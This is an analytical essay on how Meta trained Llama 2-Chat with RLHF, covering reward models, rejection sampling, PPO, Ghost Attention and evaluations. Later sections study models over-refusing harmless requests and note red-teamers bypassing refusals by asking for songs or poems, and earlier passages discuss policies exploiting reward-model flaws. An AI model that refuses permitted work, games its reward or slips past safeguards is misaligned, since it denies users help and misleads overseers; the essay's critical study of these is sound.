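Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. By that standard, the safety model did well, but the helpfulness model scored the rejected response higher on nearly one in five "significantly better" pairs. Some of these disagreements may be annotators' mistakes. Random errors also tend to cancel out when training uses many scores, so a reward model with this error rate can still improve the policy.

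A reward model's consistent errors don't cancel out, and they may barely lower its test accuracy. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of the policy's answers contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one such answer and one ordinary answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 4 points. But suppose the developer samples 20 answers to each prompt and trains the policy on the highest-scoring one. The chance that at least one of the 20 has an invented citation is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, so about a third of the new training answers would have the flaw.

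Touvron and colleagues write that, everything else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves Llama 2-Chat. This claim is too strong if "improving" means raising accuracy on ordinary test pairs, because policy training may produce answers unlike those in the test. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

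To check whether its reward models' scores had diverged from human preferences, Meta also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. It found no sign of divergence. Touvron and colleagues suggest that repeatedly updating the reward models may have helped prevent it. But Meta's main reward models had also learned from public preference data, so all the models could have shared some errors.

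### More data or fresher data

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing data available each week to see whether more annotation was still worthwhile. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Touvron and colleagues conclude that more annotations would bring further improvement.

This was a good reason to keep collecting comparisons, but it doesn't show why the new ones helped. Each later stage had both more comparisons and fresher ones. Meta's helpfulness test set pooled held-out pairs from every batch. If Meta used it here, a reward model trained on the first four batches also had to rank responses from ten later batches, some from policies that didn't exist when its training data was collected. Each new batch would then have made the training data more like the test data, so accuracy could have risen because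 of freshness alone, quantity alone or both.

Meta had enough data to roughly separate the effect of more data from the effect of newer data. Batch 14 was larger than the first six batches combined, so Meta could have trained one reward model on those six batches and another on an equal number of comparisons from batch 14, then tested both on held-out pairs from batch 14. In one design, Wolf and colleagues similarly kept the amount of reward-model data constant from round to round by drawing a smaller sample from each round as the rounds accumulated.

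Meta had also made the prompts harder and added annotators, so comparing equal amounts of earlier and later data would not isolate the effect of fresher responses. That would require new answers to the old prompts, with the same people judging the old and new answers.

A more direct test would measure how much accuracy an old reward model loses on a new policy's responses, but the Llama 2 paper does not report one. Meta could have compared the reward model from batch 5 with the final one on the same held-out pairs from batch 14. Using the same pairs would matter because the responses in each pair became closer in quality over time, so accuracy would probably have fallen on the later batches anyway.

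Other researchers have come closer to measuring this, with mixed results. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared PPO using a fixed reward model with PPO using one that kept adapting to the current policy's responses, without new human labels. The task was to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The policy learned faster with the adapting reward model and made better decisions on a separate test set, which suggests the fixed one had become a worse guide.

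In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, a reward stayed close to accurate as the policy changed. Researchers checked it against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during a training run. Throughout the run, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the run lasted only 100 steps, the policy had 1.7 billion parameters, and every answer was either correct or incorrect. Llama 2-Chat had up to 70 billion parameters and changed over months of training, and the preferences its reward models had to predict have no answer key.

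## Llama 2: how RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 were trained

Meta used its retrained reward models to train five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For most of the project it used rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Meta added PPO, the more common method, near the end.

### Keeping the best of several answers

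Each new batch of comparisons also brought new prompts, including adversarial ones that annotators had written for safety. For each prompt, the most recent 70-billion-parameter policy generated K answers. Meta scored them with its best reward model at the time, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned on the kept answers, much as it had earlier done with human-written ones. Anthropic had used the best of several answers mainly to collect comparisons, but Meta also trained the policy on the best answers.

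Here is a small example with invented scores, where K is 4:

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a rhyming poem about autumn | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Explain how a mortgage works | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Plan a week of cheap dinners | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Average | | | | | 0.74 | 0.55 |

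The model would train on answer 2 for the poem, answer 3 for the mortgage and answer 4 for the dinners. Their scores average 0.74, while a typical answer from the same model scores about 0.55. Touvron and colleagues call this gap the potential gain from rejection sampling. They plotted the highest and median scores for between 1 and 100 answers per prompt, averaged over the training prompts. As the number of answers grew, the median stayed about level, but the highest score kept rising because each extra answer was another chance of a good one.

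Each further gain takes more samples as K grows. If a model's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 10 answers averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 averages 2.5, so the first nine extra answers add 1.5 standard deviations and the next ninety add only 1.

The gap also overstates the improvement that people would notice, because answers that the reward model overrates are more likely to score highest. If true quality and the reward model's error were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the top answer's lead would, on average, be error. The gain is only "potential" because a model trained on its best answers will still write some ordinary ones.

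Meta's rule of picking the best answer to each prompt keeps every prompt in the training data. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 2*, describe an alternative that takes the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In the example, the top three are two answers about mortgages and one about dinners, so the model would get no poem to learn from. Lambert warns that this alternative can favour easy prompts. Meta's rule avoids that problem, but the best answer to a hard prompt may still be poor.

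Rejection sampling also discards most of the model's answers. With 30 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, Meta would have generated 300,000 answers and trained on 10,000. It would have made no further use of the reward model's low scores for the other 290,000, although they indicate what the policy should avoid. *RS-DPO* (2024), which combines rejection sampling with a method that trains on pairs of answers, suggests that plain rejection sampling did not do very well in its tests partly because of this waste and partly because a single stage of supervised fine-tuning can overfit.

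Touvron and colleagues don't disclose K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, for any version. Their plots go up to 100 answers, but Meta may not have used that many in training. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes an iterative version that collects 2,048 answers, each the best of 32, before each update. Touvron and colleagues also don't explain how Meta used its two reward models in rejection sampling. They mention only the "best reward model accessible", whereas for PPO they give an exact rule for combining the safety and helpfulness scores. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, and knows of no fully open reproduction.

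### Raising the temperature

Rejection sampling needs varied answers, and Meta used the sampling temperature to control how much they varied. A temperature T changes each token's probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, then at T = 1.25 these become about 85% and 15%. Over a few hundred tokens, such changes can lead to quite different answers. If the temperature is too high, though, the model picks too many unlikely tokens and most of its answers get worse.

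Touvron and colleagues sampled 1 to 100 answers at different temperatures and compared the highest scores, using one model with only supervised fine-tuning and another after RLHF. The best temperature changed with training. For the RLHF model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers, above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert gives as usual. RLHF probably concentrates the model's probability on the kinds of answer that were favored earlier in training, so the sampled answers would be too similar at the old temperature. Touvron and colleagues conclude that developers with limited compute have to readjust the temperature as the model changes.

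After RLHF, the model's answers to creative prompts still became more varied at higher temperatures, while its answers to factual prompts stayed much the same. Meta tested this by sampling 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measuring how much the wording overlapped. Consistency is good if the answer is right, but if the model gives the same wrong date 25 times, rejection sampling has no correct answer to select, and another round won't fix the mistake.

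### Starting again from the base model

According to Touvron and colleagues, Meta started from the base model for each new RLHF version, so V3 was not made by training V2 further. They mention this only in passing, in their discussion of temperature, and don't specify whether "base model" means the pretrained model or one that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Other projects have made both choices. The iterative version in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* fine-tunes the current model each time. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with STaR, an earlier method that returns to the original pretrained model at every iteration. Restarting prevents the side effects of one fine-tuning stage from building up in the next. But V3 therefore inherited none of V2's weights, so what V2 had learned in training could reach V3 only through the data. If V2 could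 do something well but few of its selected answers showed it, V3 had little chance to learn it.

Only the 70B model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 34B models on the 70B model's selected answers, so that they learned to imitate the larger model, which is a form of distillation. This saved computing because all the models shared one set of answers, and it gave the smaller models better examples than they could have generated themselves. However, their training at this stage didn't include their own typical mistakes. A 7B model may also learn to state facts as confidently as the 70B model without having learned the facts. Meta had tried to avoid this kind of mismatch between its reward models and policies. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this distillation for future work.

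### The five versions

At each iteration Meta trained several candidates and used the latest reward models to make a first choice between them. The five numbered versions differed in these known ways:

| Version | Answers used for rejection sampling | Training method | Other known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V1 | Presumably from a supervised model | Rejection sampling | First version trained with RLHF |
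| RLHF-V2 | Only those from the preceding iteration | Rejection sampling | None reported |
| RLHF-V3 | Only those from RLHF-V2 | Rejection sampling | Worse at rhyming; Meta applied Ghost Attention afterwards |
| RLHF-V4 | Top answers from all earlier iterations | Rejection sampling | First version with the wider pool of answers |
| RLHF-V5 | Top answers from all earlier iterations | Rejection sampling, then PPO | First version clearly identified as having a PPO stage |

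The entries for V4 and V5 involve some interpretation. Touvron and colleagues write that they used only rejection sampling "until RLHF (V4)" and combined it with PPO after that, which could mean that PPO began with V4 or with V5. It had begun by V5 at the latest, because they label an example answer as coming from RLHF-V5 with PPO. They also describe applying PPO to the rejection-sampling model "before sampling again", but since V5 was the last version, it's unclear how often, if at all, a model trained with PPO generated the answers for another stage of rejection sampling.

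"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" doesn't disclose which of the fourteen batches of comparisons went into the reward model behind each version. A reader can't work out, for instance, whether the reward model behind V2 was trained on 50,000 comparisons or 500,000. The paper also leaves out when Meta finished each version, how many prompts Meta used, and how many old and new answers it mixed from V4 onward.

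### What V3 lost

V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at some things. Touvron and colleagues report that it struggled more than those versions to write rhyming lines in poems. They found this by reading the model's outputs, and they don't report a rhyming test or name any other abilities that declined.

The Llama 2 paper treats V3's weaker rhyming as forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills when it trains on new data. But Meta trained V3 from the base model, not from V2, so further training could not have erased V2's skill at poems. More likely, good rhymes had become rare in the answers V3 learned from. V2 wrote all of those answers, and a reward model that gave more weight to clarity, politeness and completeness may have given lower scores to the poems that rhymed best, leaving them out of V3's training data. If Meta had kept using only the latest version's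 answers, the next version would have learned entirely from V3's, and a small weakness could have grown with each version.

From the next iteration on, Meta also used top-scoring answers from all earlier iterations. In the invented example above, the best new poem about autumn scored 0.62. Suppose an earlier version had written one that scored 0.74. Under the old rule, Meta would train the next model on the 0.62 poem, but now it could use the earlier one. To compare the poems fairly, Meta would have to score both with the same reward model, since two separately trained reward models may not share a scale. Touvron and colleagues don't say whether Meta rescored the old answers, or whether it kept only the higher-scoring answer when a prompt had both an old and a new one, or trained on both.

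Meta reports that the change brought considerable improvements and effectively solved the earlier problems, but acknowledges that it presents no figures. The explanation is plausible, and mixing in older data is a standard remedy. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's post-training of an open model, calls this replay and describes it as simple and effective. It distinguishes between replaying the original training data and replaying text that the original model generates. Meta's remedy is closer to the second, because its old answers came from earlier versions of the policy.

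However, V4's reward model almost certainly learned from much more data than V3's, because the pool of comparisons was growing so fast. If Meta had trained a new version after every third batch, V3's reward model would have had about 503,000 of Meta's own comparisons and V4's about 958,000, though the real schedule may have been quite different. The extra data alone could have improved the poems. To separate its effect from that of the older answers, Meta would have had to train V4 twice with the same reward model, once with the older answers and once without them.

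The remedy brings back high-scoring answers whether or not they show a skill the model has lost. If the reward model undervalued rhyme in the first place, it could pass over the best old poems again. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes a more targeted method for training on problems with checkable answers, which revisits prompts the model had previously mastered. It reports that none of the earlier replay methods it reviews prioritised such prompts by whether the model had since got worse at them. Checking for this is easier with a maths problem than with a poem, but Meta could at least have kept a fixed set of prompts for each skill and compared every new version's answers with the old ones.

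### Ghost Attention

Early RLHF versions tended to stop following instructions that were meant to apply throughout a conversation. For instance, a model asked to act as a public figure might drop the role a few messages later. After V3, Meta addressed this with a training technique it called Ghost Attention.

The technique changes the fine-tuning data. Meta took a conversation, added an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" to every user message, and had the latest RLHF model answer. With the instruction repeated in each message, the model had little trouble following it. Meta then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tuned the model on the final answer, so that it learned to behave as though the instruction were still in every message. Meta excluded the earlier assistant messages from the loss because they no longer matched the instruction.

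In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention referred correctly to a role or hobby from the first message 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4, and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it did so 100% of the time up to turn 20. However, the test covered only public figures and hobbies, which were also among the instructions in the training data.

### Adding PPO

In rejection sampling, the policy writes all its answers before training on any of them, so by the end of the stage it is still learning from what its starting version wrote. In PPO, the policy writes one answer to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy updates before writing the next batch. Touvron and colleagues describe the methods as differing in breadth, because rejection sampling draws many answers to the same prompt, and in depth, because PPO makes many updates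 in sequence. They add that Meta's repeated versions narrowed the difference, since rejection sampling drew from an updated model with each new version.

PPO looks for the policy whose answers earn the highest average reward over the training prompts. Writing S for the safety model's score and H for the helpfulness model's score, both between 0 and 1, Meta calculated the reward like this:

C = S, if the prompt has a safety tag or S is below 0.15

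C = H, otherwise

reward = whiten( logit(C) ) − β × KL

Meta had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. Only the safety score counted for those prompts and for any other answer that looked unsafe. Otherwise, the helpfulness score counted.

The reward models produce a score between 0 and 1 by passing a raw number through the function σ, which squeezes the extremes together. The logit reverses this:

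logit(C) = ln( C / (1 − C) )

Raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 increases its logit by 0.70, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the logit by only 0.04. Without the logit step, improving an answer that already scores close to 1 would add little to the reward that PPO maximizes. Whitening normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stability and for keeping the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty.

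The last term is the KL penalty, measured against the original policy, presumably the rejection-sampling model from which PPO started. For a single answer, a simple estimate of KL is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for that answer to the original policy's. β scales the penalty, and Meta set it to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models.

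The response about Ponzi schemes described earlier, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, shows how much depends on the tag. Suppose that the logits in its batch have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the answer has 200 tokens and that training has raised the log-probability of each by 0.1 on average. The KL estimate is then 20, and with β at 0.005 the penalty is 0.10:

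| Step | Prompt without a safety tag | Prompt with a safety tag |
|---|---|---|
| Score that counts | Helpfulness, 0.98 | Safety, 0.21 |
| After the logit | 3.89 | −1.32 |
| After whitening | 1.45 | −1.16 |
| After the KL penalty | 1.35 | −1.26 |

PPO would make this answer less likely with the tag but more likely without it, because a safety score of 0.21 is above the cutoff. Tagging therefore mattered a good deal, especially since the cutoff alone missed many unsafe responses. Touvron and colleagues don't explain how Meta assigned the tags or how often they were wrong.

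The reward also jumps at the cutoff. If the same answer to an untagged prompt had scored 0.14 for safety, its logit would have been −1.82 instead of 3.89. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to get just past the cutoff but none to become safer after that.

Tagged prompts carry the opposite risk. The refusal to help someone sell broken cars scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If the prompt is tagged, the reward uses the logit of the safety score, 2.94, so PPO would tend to encourage the refusal, which is right in this case. But if a harmless request were tagged by mistake, the reward would ignore how unhelpful a refusal was. This may have contributed to Meta's problem with false refusals, although Touvron and colleagues don't examine the connection.

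Each PPO iteration used a batch of 512, which Meta split into groups of 64 with one update per group. Meta set PPO's clipping limit at 0.2, so the policy gained nothing extra by making a token from a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as it had been when the policy generated it. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. If the batch size counts answers, a full run used roughly 102,000 to 205,000 of them. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a full run took about 18 to 37 hours.

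Generating answers was a bottleneck at first, because Meta had split the model's weights across many processors to save memory, which made generation about 20 times slower. The team worked around this by gathering the weights on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards.

The paper gives β settings for every model size, which implies that the smaller models also went through PPO. If so, PPO was the first stage in which they learned from their own answers as well as the 70B model's.

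Touvron and colleagues found the KL penalty useful for keeping training stable and reducing reward hacking. But it penalizes good and bad changes alike. In the worked case, it took 0.10 off a reward of 1.45, which would do little to stop a policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The 2024 Interconnects post *How RLHF works, part 2* adds that a model usually has enough parameters to change substantially while still satisfying the constraint on the data used to measure it. A model could therefore stay close to its original on the PPO prompts but drift on other prompts.

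### Safety context distillation

Meta also used context distillation to produce better training answers to hard adversarial prompts. A chat model often responds more safely when its instructions remind it to be safe, and context distillation trains the model to do so without needing the reminder in every conversation. Meta put a safety instruction, or preprompt, in front of an adversarial prompt and had the model answer. It then removed the preprompt and fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to the prompt alone. Ghost Attention is partly based on this method.

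Meta generated the preprompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". Because annotators had labelled adversarial prompts by type of risk, Meta could make the instructions more specific. For a prompt about fraud, the preprompt could include an instruction to decline the request and suggest legal alternatives. General preprompts raised the safety reward model's scores, and specific ones raised them further.

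Context distillation could make answers to ordinary prompts worse and cause false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial prompts. It could make those answers worse too. When asked whether the Republican Party's elephant symbol meant that its members were fat and lazy, the original model answered no and explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, the model criticised the stereotype but did not explain the symbol's origin.

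Meta used the safety reward model to filter out such failures, keeping the answer written with the preprompt only if it scored higher than the original answer to the same prompt. For example, Meta would train on a new answer that scored 0.85 if the original had scored 0.30, but not on one that scored 0.88 if the original had scored 0.92. Touvron and colleagues report that context distillation substantially raised the scores of bad answers but could lower those of good ones, so the filter removed many of the losses while keeping most of the benefit.

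Touvron and colleagues describe context distillation as a quick way to get better first responses to difficult prompts, which RLHF could then improve, but they don't specify which of the five versions used it. The filter for distilled answers relied on a reward model that could score a flat refusal very highly. It could reject a new answer that looked less safe than the old one, but a vague answer might well pass if it sounded cautious enough. Requiring that the helpfulness score not fall would have been a simple extra check, but the paper doesn't mention one.

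## Llama 2: the gains Meta reported

Meta compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both sets after RLHF-V3. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these reward models may be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-4 pick the better answer. The lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

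### Automatic judges

Meta's reward models were a poor measure of progress because Meta had trained the policy to score well on them. If they scored some trait too highly, each version would show more of it, and its win rate would rise even if readers didn't care about that trait. ChatGPT wasn't trained on these scores, so it would get no such boost. Meta had also used the scores to choose each version from several candidates, and the highest of several scores is usually inflated a little by chance.

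This also affects a chart of reward scores for successive versions, from the supervised models to the later RLHF ones. The lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear, and the whole distribution moves toward higher scores. Touvron and colleagues infer that the reward model steered the policy away from bad answers. They may be right, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that training almost always raises these scores, even after people stop seeing any improvement.

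GPT-4 was a more neutral judge, and Meta randomly swapped the order of the two answers so that any bias towards the first would cancel out. But GPT-4 had agreed with Meta's annotators on fewer than 59% of the held-out comparisons. If its disagreements were random and equally frequent here, even a model that the annotators always preferred would win only about 59% of the time. A win rate above 60% therefore suggests that the pairs with ChatGPT were easier to judge, or that GPT-4's judgments differed from the annotators' in a way that favoured Llama 2-Chat.

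Small differences between versions could also be noise. On 584 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points.

### Human raters

Meta also used human evaluations to check major versions, but Touvron and colleagues give results only for the final models. Three raters judged each pair of answers, either choosing the better one, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", or calling them about the same. The 70B model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost the remaining 32.5%.

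| Judge | Prompts | Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety and 584 helpfulness | Above 50% on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | 4,173 | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Excluding ties, human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat 52.6% of the time, clearly less often than GPT-4 did. The prompts also differed, so GPT-4's preferences may not explain the whole gap.

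If each prompt counts once, the 3.5-point lead over ChatGPT has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance in which prompts Meta collected probably doesn't explain the lead, but the evaluation setup could. Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, an increase more than twice the size of the lead. On single-turn prompts, it rose to nearly 49%. ChatGPT may have done better with the instruction because the instruction closely matched what the raters were looking for.

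The mix of prompts also mattered. It covered factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue. Touvron and colleagues say it included no coding or reasoning prompts, although one of their examples is a percentage problem about jelly beans with an instruction to show the reasoning. Leaving out coding probably helped Llama 2-Chat. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the pretrained 70B model scored 29.9%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind this version of ChatGPT. Leaving out school-level maths probably mattered less, because the two models' scores were almost equal on GSM8K, a standard test of it.

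ChatGPT did better on language assistance, and Llama 2-Chat did better on factual questions. But Meta found cases in which both factual answers were correct and the raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style, so its lead on those questions doesn't show that it made fewer factual errors. In longer conversations, the raters judged only the final answer. They also agreed less when comparing ChatGPT with Llama 2-Chat than when one model was clearly better. Using more raters probably wouldn't have changed the results much, since earlier trials with five raters per pair gave similar results.

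Public rankings show a similar gap between automatic judges and people. In December 2023, the 70B chat model ranked fourth on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to approximate human preferences on a fixed set of prompts (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *XSTest*). It ranked 19th on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The two rankings may have covered different models, so the 15-place difference doesn't measure GPT-4's bias. But Llama 2-Chat did much worse where Meta controlled neither the prompts nor the instructions to raters.

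### Checks for reward hacking

Meta checked whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward models, which would have made the win rates they gave unreliable. In the comparison with people's quality ratings described earlier, average reward scores rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety.

This is good evidence that the scores were informative for typical answers, but a small number of answers that exploited the reward models would barely change the averages. Touvron and colleagues also don't specify which model version generated the answers, so the test may have included few from later versions.

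The general reward model that Meta trained on public preference data might also have failed to reveal errors it shared with Meta's own, such as a preference for length. Wolf and colleagues call this bias a commonly reported form of overoptimization, and the responses in Meta's comparisons had become much longer over the project. If both reward models favoured length, their scores would have risen together and Meta would have seen no divergence.

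Annotators compared each new version's answers with the previous version's on fresh prompts. Over five versions, their choices would have been the most direct measure of how much each version improved on the last. Touvron and colleagues describe the comparison as a final safeguard against regressions but don't report the results.

Meta saw no divergence between reward scores and human preference. It suggested that repeated updates helped prevent divergence, but this is still a hypothesis because Meta reports no parallel run with an old reward model for comparison.

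Other explanations are plausible. If human judgements improve for a while even under a fixed reward model, Meta may have stopped early enough each time, helped in PPO by the KL penalty and held-out prompts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also cites earlier evidence that larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimization, and Meta had large reward models and plenty of training data.

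The simulation by Wolf and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support, since overoptimization tended to shrink as their reward models learned from new answers. In the simulation, restarting each policy from the supervised model was robust, while the other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Meta restarted each version from the base model, so the restarts may also explain some of the gains. Meta could have tested its hypothesis by training V4 a second time with V3's reward models and asking people to compare the two policies.

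### Fewer unsafe answers

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to provoke unsafe answers from the models, a practice called red teaming. Meta counted how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. Meta changed the model between exercises, and for the 7B model this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several of them.

The testers reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got around the early models' refusals. They found that somewhat later models often warned that the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway, but that the latest models no longer did this.

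The fall from 1.8 to 0.45 is better evidence than a rising safety score because people were looking for new weaknesses. But Touvron and colleagues don't report how many people tested the 7B model each time, or which versions they tested. The fall may understate the improvement if the same testers came back with more experience, or overstate it if less skilled testers replaced them. Each new candidate also resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise. That figure is less impressive, since Meta trained on data from the exercises and the model may have learned those particular prompts.

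In a separate evaluation, raters judged the final models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as the other models or less often, but Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards were probably biased in its favour. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had a violation rate of around 4%, similar to that of the 34B Llama 2-Chat, partly because it often answered in only one or two sentences. However, its average rating for safety and helpfulness combined was much lower.

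To test the effect of safety data, Meta fine-tuned six copies of the pretrained model on the same helpfulness data plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the safety data. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

Meta's reward models again scored the answers, but the result is fairly convincing evidence that more safety data helps, because the rest of the training stayed the same. It doesn't show that Meta needed repeated rounds, because Meta trained each copy once on data it already had and didn't use any copy's answers to train the next.

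Individual answers show a cost that the average helpfulness score hides. One prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. Another asked the model to play someone who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, then invited that person out for a slice. Touvron and colleagues give these scores:

| Safety data used | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness |
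|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Some loss of helpfulness may be justified on the roast prompt, since the early jokes were quite insulting. The loss had no benefit on the pizza prompt, where the model trained with all the safety data declined the request and objected to the word "abomination". Its safety score still went up.

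### More false refusals

Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to measure how often such false refusals happened. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% as the amount of safety data increased. These percentages correspond to one and eight refusals, so the test set had roughly 16,000 prompts. Even if all eight answers had lost 0.8 points of helpfulness, the average over the whole set would have fallen by only 0.0004, so a stable average was no evidence against false refusals.

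Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. The false-refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%.

Röttger and colleagues found the same weakness in the released model. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Two people checked each response. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering, for example by condemning the question and then answering it.

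| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence or crime in harmless settings such as video games. Meta dropped that prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it. Even without the prompt, the model declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

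The 38% is consistent with Meta's 0.05% because Röttger and colleagues chose questions likely to cause false refusals, while Meta's helpfulness prompts rarely did. Meta's borderline prompts are a better comparison. Their 27% rate is close to the 29.6% of safe questions that the released model refused fully or partly without a system prompt, but the prompts and definitions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Neither test measures how often users encountered false refusals, which depends on how often they asked about things like killing a computer process or shooting someone in a game.

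Röttger and colleagues think that the models react too strongly to certain words. If "kill" had appeared almost only in unsafe prompts during Llama 2's safety training, the model could have learned to refuse any prompt containing it. They couldn't check this because Meta hasn't published the training data. The explanation is plausible because Meta's annotators wrote safety prompts to provoke unsafe responses.

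Later evidence suggests that more safety data doesn't have to cause more false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B trained on different kinds of safety examples. When the examples only stated a refusal, the model answered 48% of safe XSTest questions after training on 256 examples, but only 24% after training on 1,024. When the examples gave only the reasons, it answered 71% at both sizes. It complied with at most 6% of harmful requests in all four cases. Llama 2 was trained differently, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but how its safe answers were written may have mattered as much as how many there were.

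### Whether the rounds caused the gains

Llama 2-Chat almost certainly improved over the project. Meta compared versions against ChatGPT, GPT-4 confirmed the lead as a judge independent of Meta's reward models, and testers found it harder to provoke unsafe answers. The cause is much less certain, because between versions Meta collected more preference comparisons, used harder prompts and newer reward models, changed how it selected training answers, and later added PPO. The progress charts also include supervised models, so part of the rise came before any RLHF.

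Some of these changes depended on repeating the cycle, because annotators can't compare a new policy's answers until that policy exists. But Meta could have used PPO on its first RLHF version, asked for harder prompts from the start, or hired more annotators to compare the supervised model's answers. If those changes produced most of the gain, one large round might have done nearly as well as several smaller ones.

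Because of the restarts, earlier versions could affect later ones only through their data, so Meta could easily have tested how much the intermediate versions' answers added. It could have trained one more policy with the final reward models, all the prompts and the same PPO settings, but with the supervised model writing every answer for rejection sampling. If people had rated this policy as highly as V5, the intermediate versions' answers would have added little.

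The final reward models would still have learned from comparisons of those versions' answers. To remove that influence too, Meta would have needed about 1.4 million comparisons of answers from the supervised model alone, which could have cost as much as the original collection. Meta could have afforded a smaller test. Anthropic's controlled experiment the year before used about 44,000 comparisons on each side, fewer than Meta collected in its fifth week.

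## Llama 3, 2024: choosing prompts and comparisons for six rounds

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. The Llama 3.1 family followed in July and added a model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers the July models and their six rounds of post-training.

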